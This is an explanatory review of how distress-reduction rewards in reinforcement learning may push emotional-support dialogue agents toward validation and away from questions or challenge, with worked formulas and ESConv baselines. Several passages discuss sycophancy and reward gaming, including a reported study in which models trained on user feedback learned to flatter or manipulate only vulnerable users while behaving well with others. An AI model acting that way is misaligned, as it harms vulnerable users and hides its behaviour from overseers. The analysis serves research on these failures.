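# How rewards for reducing distress change the support strategies that dialogue agents use

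## Support strategies and the reward for feeling better

In an emotional support conversation, a supporter tries over several turns to ease someone's distress about a problem. Suppose that person, the seeker, writes, "My sister hasn't spoken to me since I missed her wedding rehearsal, and I feel awful." The supporter could validate the feeling ("That sounds painful, and it's obvious how much she means to you"), ask about the situation ("What did she say the last time you talked?") or suggest something to do ("Could you send her a short note to say you're sorry?").

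Questions, reassurance and advice are all reasonable ways to support someone in distress, and most conversations will need more than one of them. Language models now provide this support too, and some researchers train them with a distress-reduction reward, a training signal that rises as the seeker's negative emotion falls during the conversation. This reward includes no instructions about which moves to use, but it may still change an agent's strategy mix, the share of its replies that uses each kind of move, because some moves may raise the reward more reliably than others. Testing for this change requires a list of moves, a definition of the reward and a way of counting the moves, all of which involve complications.

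### The ESConv labels

Much of the research takes its list of support strategies from one dataset, ESConv. To build it, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, paired crowdworkers in text chats about the seeker's own troubles, such as a breakup, a job crisis or pressure at school, and kept 1,053 of the conversations. A later release, which *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (2022) uses, has 1,300. Applicants for the supporter role had to pass a tutorial first, and only 425 of 5,449 did. The researchers wanted the kind of help that friends, relatives or peers give each other, rather than professional counselling.

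In the tutorial, supporters learned a three-stage procedure adapted from the psychologist Clara Hill's helping-skills model. In Hill's model, the helper finds out what is wrong (exploration), brings the person to a deeper understanding of themselves (insight), and then helps them decide what to do (action). Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting, which they define as support through empathy and understanding. They did so because insight usually requires the helper to reinterpret the other person's behaviour and feelings, which is difficult and risky for inexperienced helpers. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review, describes exploration, comforting and action as typically following in that order, though supporters were told in the tutorial to depart from it when the conversation required it.

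Within the stages, supporters chose among eight strategies. The replies in the table are invented answers to the message about the sister.

| ESConv label | What the supporter does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for information that helps the seeker spell out the problem | "What did she say the last time you talked?" | Questioning |
| Restatement or Paraphrasing | Puts the seeker's account more concisely | "So you missed the rehearsal, and she's been silent since." | Borderline |
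| Reflection of Feelings | Names and describes the seeker's feelings | "You feel guilty, and a bit shut out." | Validation |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | "I missed my brother's graduation and felt terrible for weeks." | Borderline |
| Affirmation and Reassurance | Affirms the seeker's strengths, encourages | "You clearly care about her, and you can get through this." | Validation |
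| Providing Suggestions | Proposes a change without dictating it | "Could you send her a short note?" | Problem-solving |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources | "There are mediators who help with family rifts." | Problem-solving |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or does anything else | "Hi, I'm glad you wrote." | None |

The last column, which is not part of ESConv, groups the labels by what they do in a conversation. Three labels are hard to place. A restatement shows the seeker that someone has listened, but the example Liu and colleagues give ends by asking whether the paraphrase is correct, so it is also partly a question. They define self-disclosure as a way to express empathy, but a story about one's own brother can easily turn into advice. "Others" covers whatever the other labels don't. Any total for validation therefore depends on where a researcher puts restatements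 and self-disclosures, and it is safer to report those separately.

None of the eight labels covers challenge, a reply that disagrees with the seeker's account or points to the seeker's own part in the problem ("Might she feel that you put her second?"). Hill's model includes a skill called challenging, in which the helper points out discrepancies or irrational beliefs that the person is unaware of or unwilling to change. Liu and colleagues left it out because they judged that it usually takes professional experience and is too difficult for an average person.

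Leaving out a label for challenges was sensible for crowdworkers, but it makes it harder to tell whether a reward makes agents more agreeable. Annotators must label a challenge as Question, Information or Others, and a model that picks its next move from the eight labels cannot pick a challenge. So a study that counts only ESConv labels can detect a loss of questions or suggestions, but not whether training made an agent less willing to disagree.

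The peer setting also affects the labels. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), which applies the same eight labels to several collections of real and simulated support conversations, notes that self-disclosure and small talk are common between peers but discouraged by professional norms. If a trained agent shares fewer stories than ESConv's supporters did, the cause may be a more professional manner rather than the reward.

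### Three forms of the reward

ESConv seekers rated the intensity of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before the chat and again afterwards. The plainest distress-reduction reward is the drop between the two ratings:

$$r = \ell_{\text{start}} - \ell_{\text{end}}$$

In a sample chat that Liu and colleagues print, a student whose school has closed because of the pandemic starts at 5 and ends at 2, which gives a reward of 3. Across the dataset the averages are 4.04 before and 2.14 after. (This flatters the supporters somewhat, since a drop of at least one point was among the criteria for keeping a conversation.)

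Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, start from these rated conversations to train a counselling agent, which receives a reward only when the dialogue ends. Because a fixed collection of chats may contain few good ones, they use one language model to rewrite weak replies in hindsight, a second to simulate how the conversation would have continued, and a third to estimate the reward. For the rewritten chats, the reward is therefore a model's estimate, calibrated on rated examples, and does not reflect a real person feeling better.

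Other systems do without the human seeker altogether. A user simulator, a language model that plays the seeker, can hold as many conversations as training requires. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, have the simulator report an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each of the agent's replies, and they reward the whole conversation by the final score $e_T$:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

This score measures the level of the seeker's mood, while the ESConv rating measures a change, but this difference doesn't affect the best way to respond. The agent cannot influence the seeker's mood before its first reply, so subtracting the starting mood lowers every possible reward for that scenario by the same amount. A more serious difference is that the score comes from a language model predicting what would comfort its character, rather than from a person reporting their own feelings. Those predictions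 can be too favorable. Hong and colleagues report that many language models produced overly agreeable responses when asked to continue such dialogues without further training.

The remaining form of reward comes from a critic model rather than a person or a character. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use a language model outside the conversation as the critic, to judge the seeker's state. After each exchange, they give it a multiple-choice question about whether the seeker feels worse, the same or better, or whether the conversation has solved the problem. They sample ten answers, convert each into a number and take the average, $v_t$. Once the average reaches a set threshold, the conversation counts as complete and $v_t$ is the reward. Until then, the agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each turn. After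 eight turns without success, the conversation ends as a failure and the critic's last average is the final reward.

Deng and colleagues found that the critic's verdicts on emotional support dialogues matched human labels more closely with ten sampled answers than with one. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100, was 93.4 with ten samples and 88.2 with one.

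The option "solved" makes this reward depend on more than mood. Under a pure mood reward, the agent would score the same whether an equally cheerful seeker left with a plan or without one. Deng and colleagues define completion as solving the seeker's emotional problem, so the agent has a reason to continue when the seeker merely feels better, and the penalty for each turn encourages it to finish quickly. Ignoring a very slight discount, a conversation that the critic accepts as solved at the fourth turn receives a reward of $v_4 - 0.3$, and one that takes until the seventh receives $v_7 - 0.6$. The completion rule and the turn penalty could both push an agent toward suggestions for reasons unrelated to how comforting the suggestions are. The strength of that push depends on the critic. The average of its ten answers can pass the threshold even when some of them are "better", and it may well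 accept a grateful goodbye as a solution.

In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring mood leaves out too much. They ran two seeker messages through a sentiment classifier. A perfunctory "Thank you" scored 0.758 for positivity, while a message in which the seeker showed commitment to change but admitted it would be hard scored 0.583. Their training reward instead counts how often the seeker's later messages express the personal values the supporter tried to encourage, such as benevolence or self-direction.

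The two messages are only an illustration, and a seeker's own 1–5 rating might have ranked them in the opposite order. The same researchers found that better mood and more positive value expressions tend to occur together in ESConv. Among conversations that started at intensity 5, those that ended at 1 or 2 contained an average of 7.9 positive value expressions in the seeker's last four turns, against 6.5 in those that ended at 3 or 4. A model under optimization pressure could still learn to elicit thanks without improving the seeker's mood, even if the two usually occur together among people.

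### How the reward reaches the replies

Reinforcement learning scores an agent's conversations and adjusts the model so that replies from high-scoring conversations become more likely and replies from low-scoring ones less likely. A score given only at the end of a conversation does not identify which replies contributed to it, but over many conversations, the moves that appear more often before good outcomes become more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, keeps training stable by limiting how far a single update can shift the model from its previous behaviour. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model make several attempts at the same situation and scores each by how far it is above or below the group's average.

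Systems differ in how much of the agent the reward can change. Deng and colleagues train only a strategy planner, a small language model that chooses one of the eight ESConv labels for the next turn. A larger model, which training doesn't change, then writes the reply using that label as an instruction. The reward can make this agent ask questions less often, but it can't make their wording warmer. Wang and colleagues train the whole model that writes the replies, so the reward can change tone, length and phrasing as well as the choice of strategy.

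### Counting a strategy mix

The percentages in a strategy mix depend on how the messages are labeled. In ESConv, supporters labeled their own messages by selecting a strategy and then writing a message that carried it out. To use another strategy, they sent another message, so each message has one label. Other qualified supporters later reviewed 2,545 of the labels (17.1%), and the researchers revised 139 by hand.

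Researchers often use another language model to label the strategies in a trained model's replies. Wang and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, to mark every strategy that appears in a turn, and they describe their measure as the proportion of turns in which each strategy appears. If the system has a strategy planner, researchers can also log and count the planner's choices. These choices are instructions to the writing model, and the text it produces may not match them.

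These procedures give different results for the same text. For example, an agent's replies might each contain three sentences, one reflecting a feeling, one asking a question and one making a suggestion. If annotators label each sentence, each strategy makes up a third of the mix. If they mark every strategy present in a turn, each appears in 100% of turns. If they choose only one label per turn, the strategy in the sentence they consider most important makes up the whole mix.

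The labelling method affects how we should read the claim that a mood reward drives out questions. If each unit gets one label, the shares must add up to 100%, so a larger share for validation means a smaller share for something else. If an agent asks as many questions as before but adds kind messages, the share of questions falls and the agent seems to have turned away from questioning. If annotators mark every strategy present in a unit, validation and questions can rise together, and a model that writes longer replies may show increases in nearly every strategy.

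The label sets differ too. Wang and colleagues use eleven strategies in five groups: praise, deep empathy, emotional venting, advice provision and problem analysis. None of the eleven is a question. The closest is an expression of willingness to hear the client's thoughts, which they put under emotional venting. Deep empathy includes restatements of the problem and two kinds of self-disclosure, which ESConv labels separately from Reflection of Feelings. An increase in deep empathy under this scheme could therefore be mostly paraphrase, and the labels would not directly show a decline in questioning.

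Papers can also use the same label for different strategies. ESConv defines a restatement as a concise rephrasing that helps seekers see their situation more clearly. Under the same label, the planner built by Deng and colleagues instructs the writing model to acknowledge the patient's feelings by paraphrasing their situation, which is close to validation. Comparing percentages from two papers is therefore a poor way to judge whether one reward produces more validation than another. Comparing an agent with its base model (the model before training on the reward) is much more informative, provided that the labels, the annotator and the unit of counting stay the same.

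## Why a mood reward could favour validation, and when it would not

A distress-reduction reward does not directly reward validation, so if training on it makes an agent validate more, the cause must lie in how seekers' moods respond to each move and how reinforcement learning uses those responses. There are four plausible routes. Validation might improve mood slightly more than the alternatives do, and training might enlarge that advantage. Its benefits might arrive sooner than those of a question. It might be the safest choice when the agent can't tell what a seeker wants. And the agent might try other moves, especially challenge, too rarely to learn how well they work. Each route depends on a condition that may not hold. The numbers in the worked examples are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

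### Small advantages become large ones

At a given point in a conversation, the agent can validate, question or suggest. The base model chooses move $s$ with probability $\pi_0(s)$, and $Q(s)$ is the average improvement in the seeker's mood by the end of the conversation if the agent makes that move now. A policy (the agent's set of probabilities for its moves) that only maximised expected improvement would always choose the move with the highest $Q(s)$, even if the top two values were 0.60 and 0.59. This pressure towards a single choice comes from the objective itself, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so a better algorithm would not remove it.

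Most training methods oppose that pressure with a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a number $\beta$ that sets its strength. The trained policy $\pi$ then maximises

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\,Q(s) \;-\; \beta \sum_s \pi(s)\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_0(s)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(s)$ to zero gives

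$$Q(s) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_0(s)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\log \pi(s)$ leaves $\log \pi_0(s) + Q(s)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every move. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(s) \propto \pi_0(s)\, e^{Q(s)/\beta}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation for whole replies. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) explains that the formula also applies to each step of a longer sequence, provided that $Q$ includes the value of later steps.

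The exponential turns a modest lead into a large one. Suppose the base model validates 30% of the time, asks questions 30% of the time and makes suggestions 40% of the time, and that the expected mood gains are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the three exponentials are about 403, 55 and 20. Multiplying them by the starting shares gives 121, 16.4 and 8.0, and dividing by the total gives new shares of about 83%, 11% and 6%.

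| Move | Starting share | Expected mood gain | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate | 30% | 0.6 | 36% | 83% | 98% |
| Question | 30% | 0.4 | 29% | 11% | 2% |
| Suggest | 40% | 0.3 | 35% | 6% | 0.3% |

In this example, questions improve the seeker's mood but still lose nearly two-thirds of their share at $\beta = 0.1$, because validation improves it more. The penalty slows this shift but can't be relied on to stop it. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove for their model of mathematical-reasoning training that the optimum puts almost everything on the best strategy once its lead over the runner-up is large enough relative to $\beta$. If validation starts with a 30% share, a lead of $3.8\beta$ guarantees it at least 95%.

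All of this assumes that validating replies earn more reward than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) formally analyses sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes. It shows that under weak optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common when the base model's replies that contain it earn more on average than those that don't. If questions earned more, the same mathematics would produce an agent that asks more of them. The size of the change also scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the behaviour's share in the base model, so a model that already validates in 97% of its turns has little room to validate more.

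For validation to dominate, its lead also has to hold across most situations. Suppose the numbers above describe half of all turns, and that in the other half suggestions are worth 0.6, questions 0.4 and validation 0.3. Applying the formula to each half and averaging gives 43% validation, 10% questions and 47% suggestions. Validation grows only moderately, and suggestions grow too. Questions fall sharply because they are never the best move, even though they are second-best in both halves. So amplification could reduce questioning without producing an agent that mostly comforts people.

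The formula describes an endpoint that a real training run may never reach. PPO only approximates that endpoint, and only near convergence, so the percentages are better read as the direction of change during training than as a forecast.

### Benefits that arrive late

The benefit of a question often comes in later turns. "What did she say the last time you talked?" may not improve the seeker's mood, but the answer can make the next suggestion much more useful. Whether training gives the question credit for this depends partly on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards for each turn of delay. A gain one turn away is multiplied by $\gamma$, and one two turns away by $\gamma^2$.

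Say that validating improves mood by 0.5 now and by another 0.2 on the next turn. A question improves it by 0 now but allows a suggestion worth 0.9 on the next turn. The two options are worth

$$0.5 + 0.2\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9\gamma,$$

so validation wins only while $0.5 > 0.7\gamma$, which means a discount factor below about 0.71. An agent that learned only from the immediate change in mood ($\gamma = 0$) would never ask. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), asking wins by 0.9 to 0.7.

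Discounting later rewards within the conversation is therefore a weak explanation for any preference for validation in systems that reward the final mood, as Wang and colleagues' does, or that barely discount, as Deng and colleagues' does. Some planners also simulate several turns before choosing a strategy, which is another way to credit questions for their later effects.

The bias towards validation can also return because the value of a question depends on what the agent does next. If the agent follows up with the good suggestion only some of the time and otherwise gains nothing, asking is worth 0.9 times the probability that it does. Even without discounting, asking then beats validation only if the agent makes the good suggestion more than 78% of the time. An agent that asks good questions but gives bad advice may therefore learn to stop asking, even though the problem is its advice.

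The other is that the reward stops when the conversation does. Suppose that 0.3 of the suggestion's value is the relief of having a plan, and the remaining 0.6 comes three days later when the sister writes back. Within the conversation, asking is now worth at most 0.3 against validation's 0.7 at $\gamma = 1$, and validation stays ahead at every other discount factor. A simulated seeker makes this worse because nothing happens to it after the conversation. Unless its emotion score reflects how good the plan is, the agent receives no reward for the plan's later benefit.

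### Seekers who want different things

Some people who describe a quarrel want to hear that they were right. Others want to know whether they were wrong. If agreement-seekers gain 0.8 from validation and lose 0.4 from a challenge, while everyone else gains 0.3 from validation and 0.6 from a challenge, the right reply depends on which kind of person is writing. An agent that can't tell them apart has to choose one reply for both. With a proportion $q$ of agreement-seekers, the average gains are

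$$\text{validate everyone: } 0.8q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.5q$$

$$\text{challenge everyone: } -0.4q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 - q.$$

These are equal at $q = 0.2$. Once more than 20% of seekers want agreement, validating everyone scores higher, even if a large majority would have gained more from a challenge. The threshold is this low because challenging someone who wants agreement scores 1.2 less than the right reply, while validating someone who wants honesty scores only 0.3 less.

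*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information like this, which affects the feedback but is not available to the model that learns from it. The paper shows that the outcome depends on the type of feedback. Least-squares regression on numerical ratings learns the average rating across people, and reinforcement learning on an emotion score averages in the same way. Standard learning from pairwise choices instead ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another one. With only two options, this amounts to a majority vote, so validation would win only if more than 50% of seekers favoured it. If between 20% and 50% did, a mood score would favour validation, but a vote among the same seekers would favour challenge.

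This argument assumes that the agent can't tell which seekers want agreement, and that assumption can fail. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of simulated users who sought agreement and found that endorsement rose for all users. It also reports that the opening message identified a user's goal with a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, where 0.5 would be guessing, so the message is a weak but usable clue. If the clue were equally reliable for both kinds of seeker, an ideal agent facing the gains above would do best to use it when between about 13% and 30% of seekers wanted agreement, validating those who seemed to want it and challenging the rest. Above 30%, the clue would be too weak to justify challenging anyone.

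In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest. An agent with good enough clues to recognise agreement-seekers this well would flatter only them. Its overall mix of strategies would barely change, so the targeting would be harder to detect than a general shift towards validation.

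Not knowing a person's goal is a reason for an agent to challenge them less, but it can also be a reason to ask what they want, for example, "Would it help to hear how this might look from her side, or do you mostly need someone to listen?" Asking takes a turn but resolves the uncertainty. With 20% agreement-seekers, knowing each person's goal would raise the average gain from 0.40 to 0.64, so asking is worthwhile if the person answers truthfully and the question lowers mood by less than 0.24.

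The example also assumes that the agent must pick one move. A reply such as "You clearly feel awful about this, and I wonder if she felt forgotten" validates the user's feelings and also raises the other person's perspective. If the warmth prevents most of the hurt that the second part would cause users who want agreement, the combined reply may score higher on average than either move alone.

### Moves the agent hardly ever tries

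An agent learns what a move is worth by making it and seeing the reward. In the simplest model of this process, each move has an adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient, which determines how much one update changes the score $z_s$, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_s} = \pi(s)\,\bigl(Q(s) - \bar{Q}\bigr),$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and $\bar{Q}$ is the average gain across all the moves the agent currently makes. The factor $\pi(s)$ means that a rare move gets a small update however good it is.

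Suppose the earlier agent, which validates, questions and suggests in the proportions 30, 30 and 40, also challenges once in every thousand turns, with that share taken evenly from the other three. Suppose too that challenge is by far the best move, worth 1.2 against validation's 0.6. At the start of training, the update for challenge is about 0.0008 and the update for validation is about 0.054, nearly seventy times larger. The KL formula with $\beta = 0.1$ would eventually give challenge 53% of the mix. But the formula assumes that training finds the true value of every move, and an agent that challenges so rarely may have moved far towards constant validation before it has collected much evidence about challenges.

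Sampling makes the problem worse. If each attempt has a 1% chance of containing a challenge, only about 4% of GRPO groups of four attempts will include one. The other 96% have no challenge to compare with other responses. Zhang and colleagues, who used groups of four, report that challenges were rare within a group. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes the same weakness in REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, where unlikely choices get much weaker updates than likely ones.

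A maze experiment shows that an easier reward can completely displace a larger one. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, 0.4 for reaching a safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Every maze had a route to the goal, but the safe square was much easier to reach. Under GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO, the network soon went to the safe square every time and stopped solving mazes. They also prove that when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others, which makes it hard for the policy to recover. With RLOO, the collapse happened at every safe-square reward they tried from 0.3 upwards. At 0.1, the network abandoned the safe square instead.

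Validation is like the safe square in the maze, and a well-informed suggestion like the goal, only if exploring the problem usually goes wrong for the base model. Trying to solve the maze apparently did usually go wrong for the network, which had only slight pre-training before reinforcement learning. That is doubtful for ordinary questions. A model that asks them in 30% of its turns will get plenty of evidence about their effects, and so will a planner that starts by imitating ESConv supporters. Challenging the user fits the comparison better, since ESConv has no label for it.

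Poor exploration favours whichever strategies are already common, so a base model that mostly gives advice and seldom reflects feelings is likely to keep giving advice. Researchers can also improve exploration by prompting the agent to try each strategy during training. Huang and colleagues do something similar for mathematics, giving the model prefixes that name different solution methods so that it practises all of them.

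### Support and endorsement

The best-developed published version of this worry concerns approval rather than mood. In post-training based on human preferences, raters compare two replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper that calls for language models optimised for long-term well-being, that these ratings give too much weight to how soothing and smooth a reply feels at the time. Agreement and reassurance do well on that measure. If raters reward replies that both comfort someone and accept their version of events, the ratings don't distinguish between the two, and the model learns to treat endorsement as part of being supportive.

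Their second argument is that outcomes such as less regret or a repaired relationship take weeks to appear and are hard to trace to one reply, so developers train on signals that are immediate and plentiful. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, although no single reply would get a bad rating.

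A distress-reduction reward based on mood at the end of a conversation covers more than a rating of one reply, so it can credit a question that helps only later in the conversation. But it misses anything that happens afterwards, and it does not distinguish a seeker who feels better because they have understood the problem from one who feels better because the agent blamed somebody else. The argument about confusing support with endorsement therefore applies almost unchanged, while the argument about delay applies only to effects that appear after the conversation. Anderson and colleagues support their case with earlier studies of sycophancy and press reports of users whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. They don't train a model on the reward they criticise, so they don't test their causal claim.

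Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, make a narrower argument about adolescents. They give a hypothetical example of a socially anxious teenager and two possible replies, one that validates the anxiety and one that gently asks for evidence, and claim that adult raters consistently prefer validation. They propose penalising replies whose emotional tone is too close to the user's. This seems to target the wrong thing, because it would discourage "You sound frightened", which endorses nothing, and might let through a cheerful "You did nothing wrong".

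Clinicians can fairly reply to both papers that validation is often the right way to begin. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) cites the psychologist Marsha Linehan's view that validation calms negative emotion and strengthens the relationship between therapist and client, though it warns that models may validate too early or too often. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, gives credit to replies that stay with validation before offering advice or a new perspective. Jiao and colleagues themselves accept that validation is standard practice in a crisis. In interviews for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), some experts said that agreement can help an interaction progress, but several wanted it to lead to challenge and accountability.

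This reply depends on validation becoming less effective with repetition, as a three-turn conversation shows. Suppose the gains are those from the discounting example, summed without discounting, and a suggestion needs a question first. If every validation is equally effective, validating three times is worth 1.9, while validating, asking and then suggesting is worth 1.6. If each further validation is worth half the one before, three validations are worth only about 1.2, less than the mixed sequence. In that case, a mood reward can teach an agent to comfort first and explore afterwards. But if a simulated seeker's mood improves as much after the tenth reassurance as after the first, the reward would teach the agent to keep reassuring.

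*What Users Cannot See* (2026) separates validating a user's feelings from endorsing their interpretation of events or their moral judgement of other people, and notes that warm wording makes the two hard to tell apart. For example, "It hurts that she won't answer" validates a feeling, while "She's being unfair to you" takes a side. More emotional validation may be good support, so a higher share of validation is not by itself evidence of harm.

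### Predictions for the strategy mix

If training amplifies what the base model already does, the move that earns the highest reward in the base model's own conversations should become more common, and a weaker KL penalty or longer training should strengthen this effect. Changing the user simulator so that it responds better to questions should shift the agent towards questions instead. Whether the share of questions falls depends partly on how replies are counted, since the reply with the highest reward may both validate and ask a question.

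A short horizon should affect when the agent asks questions as well as how often. Given the same simulator, an agent that learns from each turn's change in mood should ask fewer questions than one that learns from the final score. An agent trained on the final score should still ask questions early in the conversation, but not in the last turns, when they have no time to improve the score. Averaging the share of questions over whole conversations would hide this difference between early and late turns.

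When an agent can't see what seekers want, it will probably challenge them less, and the drop should be larger when a larger share of seekers want agreement. The agent could ask as many questions as before, or more. An average over all seekers would hide flattery that the agent had learned to use with only some of them, so a proper test has to label when the agent disagrees and report results separately for each seeker goal.

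If poor exploration is the cause, strategies that the agent rarely tries should stay rare even when they would earn a high reward, and agents that start from different base models should end with different mixes of strategies under the same reward. The most direct test is to prompt the agent to use challenge during training. If challenge becomes more common and stays so after the prompting stops, the reward did not select against it.

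## Strategy use in people and in models without a distress reward

These predictions are all about change, so testing them requires a baseline. An agent that comforts the seeker in half its replies may have learned to do so from a distress-reduction reward. But its base model may have done the same, it may have been prompted to, or the seekers may have been unusually upset. Human supporters and language models not rewarded for relieving distress can both serve as baselines.

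### What ESConv supporters did

The original release of ESConv has 1,053 conversations, which average 22.6 minutes and contain 14,855 supporter messages in total. The table groups the strategy labels as before and adds up Liu and colleagues' label counts within each group.

| Group | Labels and messages | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirmation and Reassurance (2,388), Reflection of Feelings (1,156) | 3,544 | 23.9% |
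| Problem-solving | Providing Suggestions (2,323), Information (904) | 3,227 | 21.7% |
| Questioning | Question (3,109) | 3,109 | 20.9% |
| Borderline | Self-disclosure (1,396), Restatement or Paraphrasing (883) | 2,279 | 15.3% |
| None | Others (2,696) | 2,696 | 18.1% |

Validation, problem-solving and questioning are almost equally common. Counting both borderline labels as validation would raise its share to 39%, still less than half of the messages.

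The mix isn't necessarily ideal. The tutorial and labelling procedure may have led supporters to use a wider range of strategies than they would have spontaneously. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* uses ESConv as a public reference for real support between people, but cautions that its fairly short chats between peers can't replace crisis-line data.

The averages also don't show how strategy use changed over time. Supporters mostly asked questions early and made suggestions later, while the share of comforting strategies stayed fairly constant. *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives percentages for a related comparison. The researchers cut ESConv conversations into excerpts of 5 to 15 turns, assigned each excerpt to a stage and recorded which strategy the supporter used.

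| Group | Exploration | Comforting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning | 24.8% | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Validation | 24.4% | 42.4% | 27.4% |
| Problem-solving | 14.9% | 15.0% | 42.9% |
| Borderline | 33.6% | 29.7% | 19.9% |

These shares aren't directly comparable with the totals above, because Kang and colleagues selected the excerpts and kept few messages labelled "Others". The shares are also grouped by stage rather than by time, which may be why validation has a clear peak here but not over the course of a conversation. The order still matters for any comparison with a trained agent, because an agent whose conversations end early will seem to ask more and suggest less than these supporters, even if it behaves exactly as they do at each point.

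Supporters usually used one strategy per turn. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, treated everything a supporter wrote before the seeker's next message as a single response. Of 13,767 responses, 2,525 (18.3%) used more than one strategy, and the longest sequence had seven. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) divides the 1,300-conversation release slightly differently and reports that 17.7% of turns used more than one strategy and only 1.9% used three or more. A model that validates, asks and suggests in every reply therefore does something these supporters rarely did, even if its totals for the three groups are as balanced as theirs.

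### Why relief doesn't identify the best strategy

Seekers in ESConv rated their distress before and after the conversation, and scored the supporter's helpfulness from 1 to 5 after every two new messages. The average helpfulness score was 4.03 in the first phase of the conversation, 4.30 in the second and 4.44 in the third. About 80% of the 6,213 helpfulness scores were a 4 or a 5.

Liu and colleagues' analysis covers the wording, timing and common sequences of the strategies, but not their relation to the fall in distress. Averaging the helpfulness scores that follow each strategy would be a misleading way to fill this gap, because suggestions come late in conversations, when scores are higher anyway.

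Suppose that the strategy has no effect at all, so that a message's score depends only on its phase. Suppose also that 70% of questions fall in the first phase, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, while suggestions are split 10%, 30% and 60%. (The splits are made up, but the phase averages are the real ones.) The expected scores are then

$$\text{questions: } 0.7(4.03) + 0.2(4.30) + 0.1(4.44) \approx 4.13$$

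$$\text{suggestions: } 0.1(4.03) + 0.3(4.30) + 0.6(4.44) \approx 4.36.$$

Suggestions score 0.23 higher although they have no effect. The earlier questions may even have raised the later scores, in which case a reader of the comparison would wrongly credit the suggestions.

Comparing whole conversations instead creates a different problem, because a supporter who sees that someone is still very upset will probably keep comforting them and put off giving advice. The conversations with the least relief would then contain the most validation, even if the validation helped. A reward model fitted to recorded chats can reproduce both errors. An agent that learns by talking to a simulator avoids them because it can try different moves in the same situation, but its results depend on how realistic the simulator is.

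The before-and-after ratings also have weaknesses. In 130 conversations, distress fell by less than one point but the other criteria were met. Liu and colleagues concluded that most of these seekers had misread the scale and rated how positive they felt. After checking other feedback, they revised and kept 92% of these conversations, or about 120, more than a tenth of the dataset. In addition, about a quarter of the conversations were about past troubles, so some of the measured relief may concern problems that were no longer pressing.

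A comparison of two versions of a chatbot offers better evidence that timing matters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an open chatbot, BlenderBot, on ESConv. One version chose each strategy based on the conversation so far, and the other drew strategies at random in the proportions found in ESConv. The two should therefore have used a similar mix of strategies, but only the first could choose when to use each one. Across 100 comparisons, crowdworkers who chatted with both preferred the first version 56 times and the random one 36 times. The advantage was clear for the helpfulness of suggestions (48 to 27) but not for comforting (47 to 39), which makes sense if reassurance is welcome at most points and advice is not. The crowdworkers judged which support they preferred rather than how much better they felt.

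This test also provides a baseline for training. In 300 conversations with people, the version that chose its own strategies used them in very similar proportions to ESConv's supporters at each point in the conversation. A planner that starts by imitating these supporters can therefore begin close to the human mix, so any later change in the mix would be easier to attribute to the reward.

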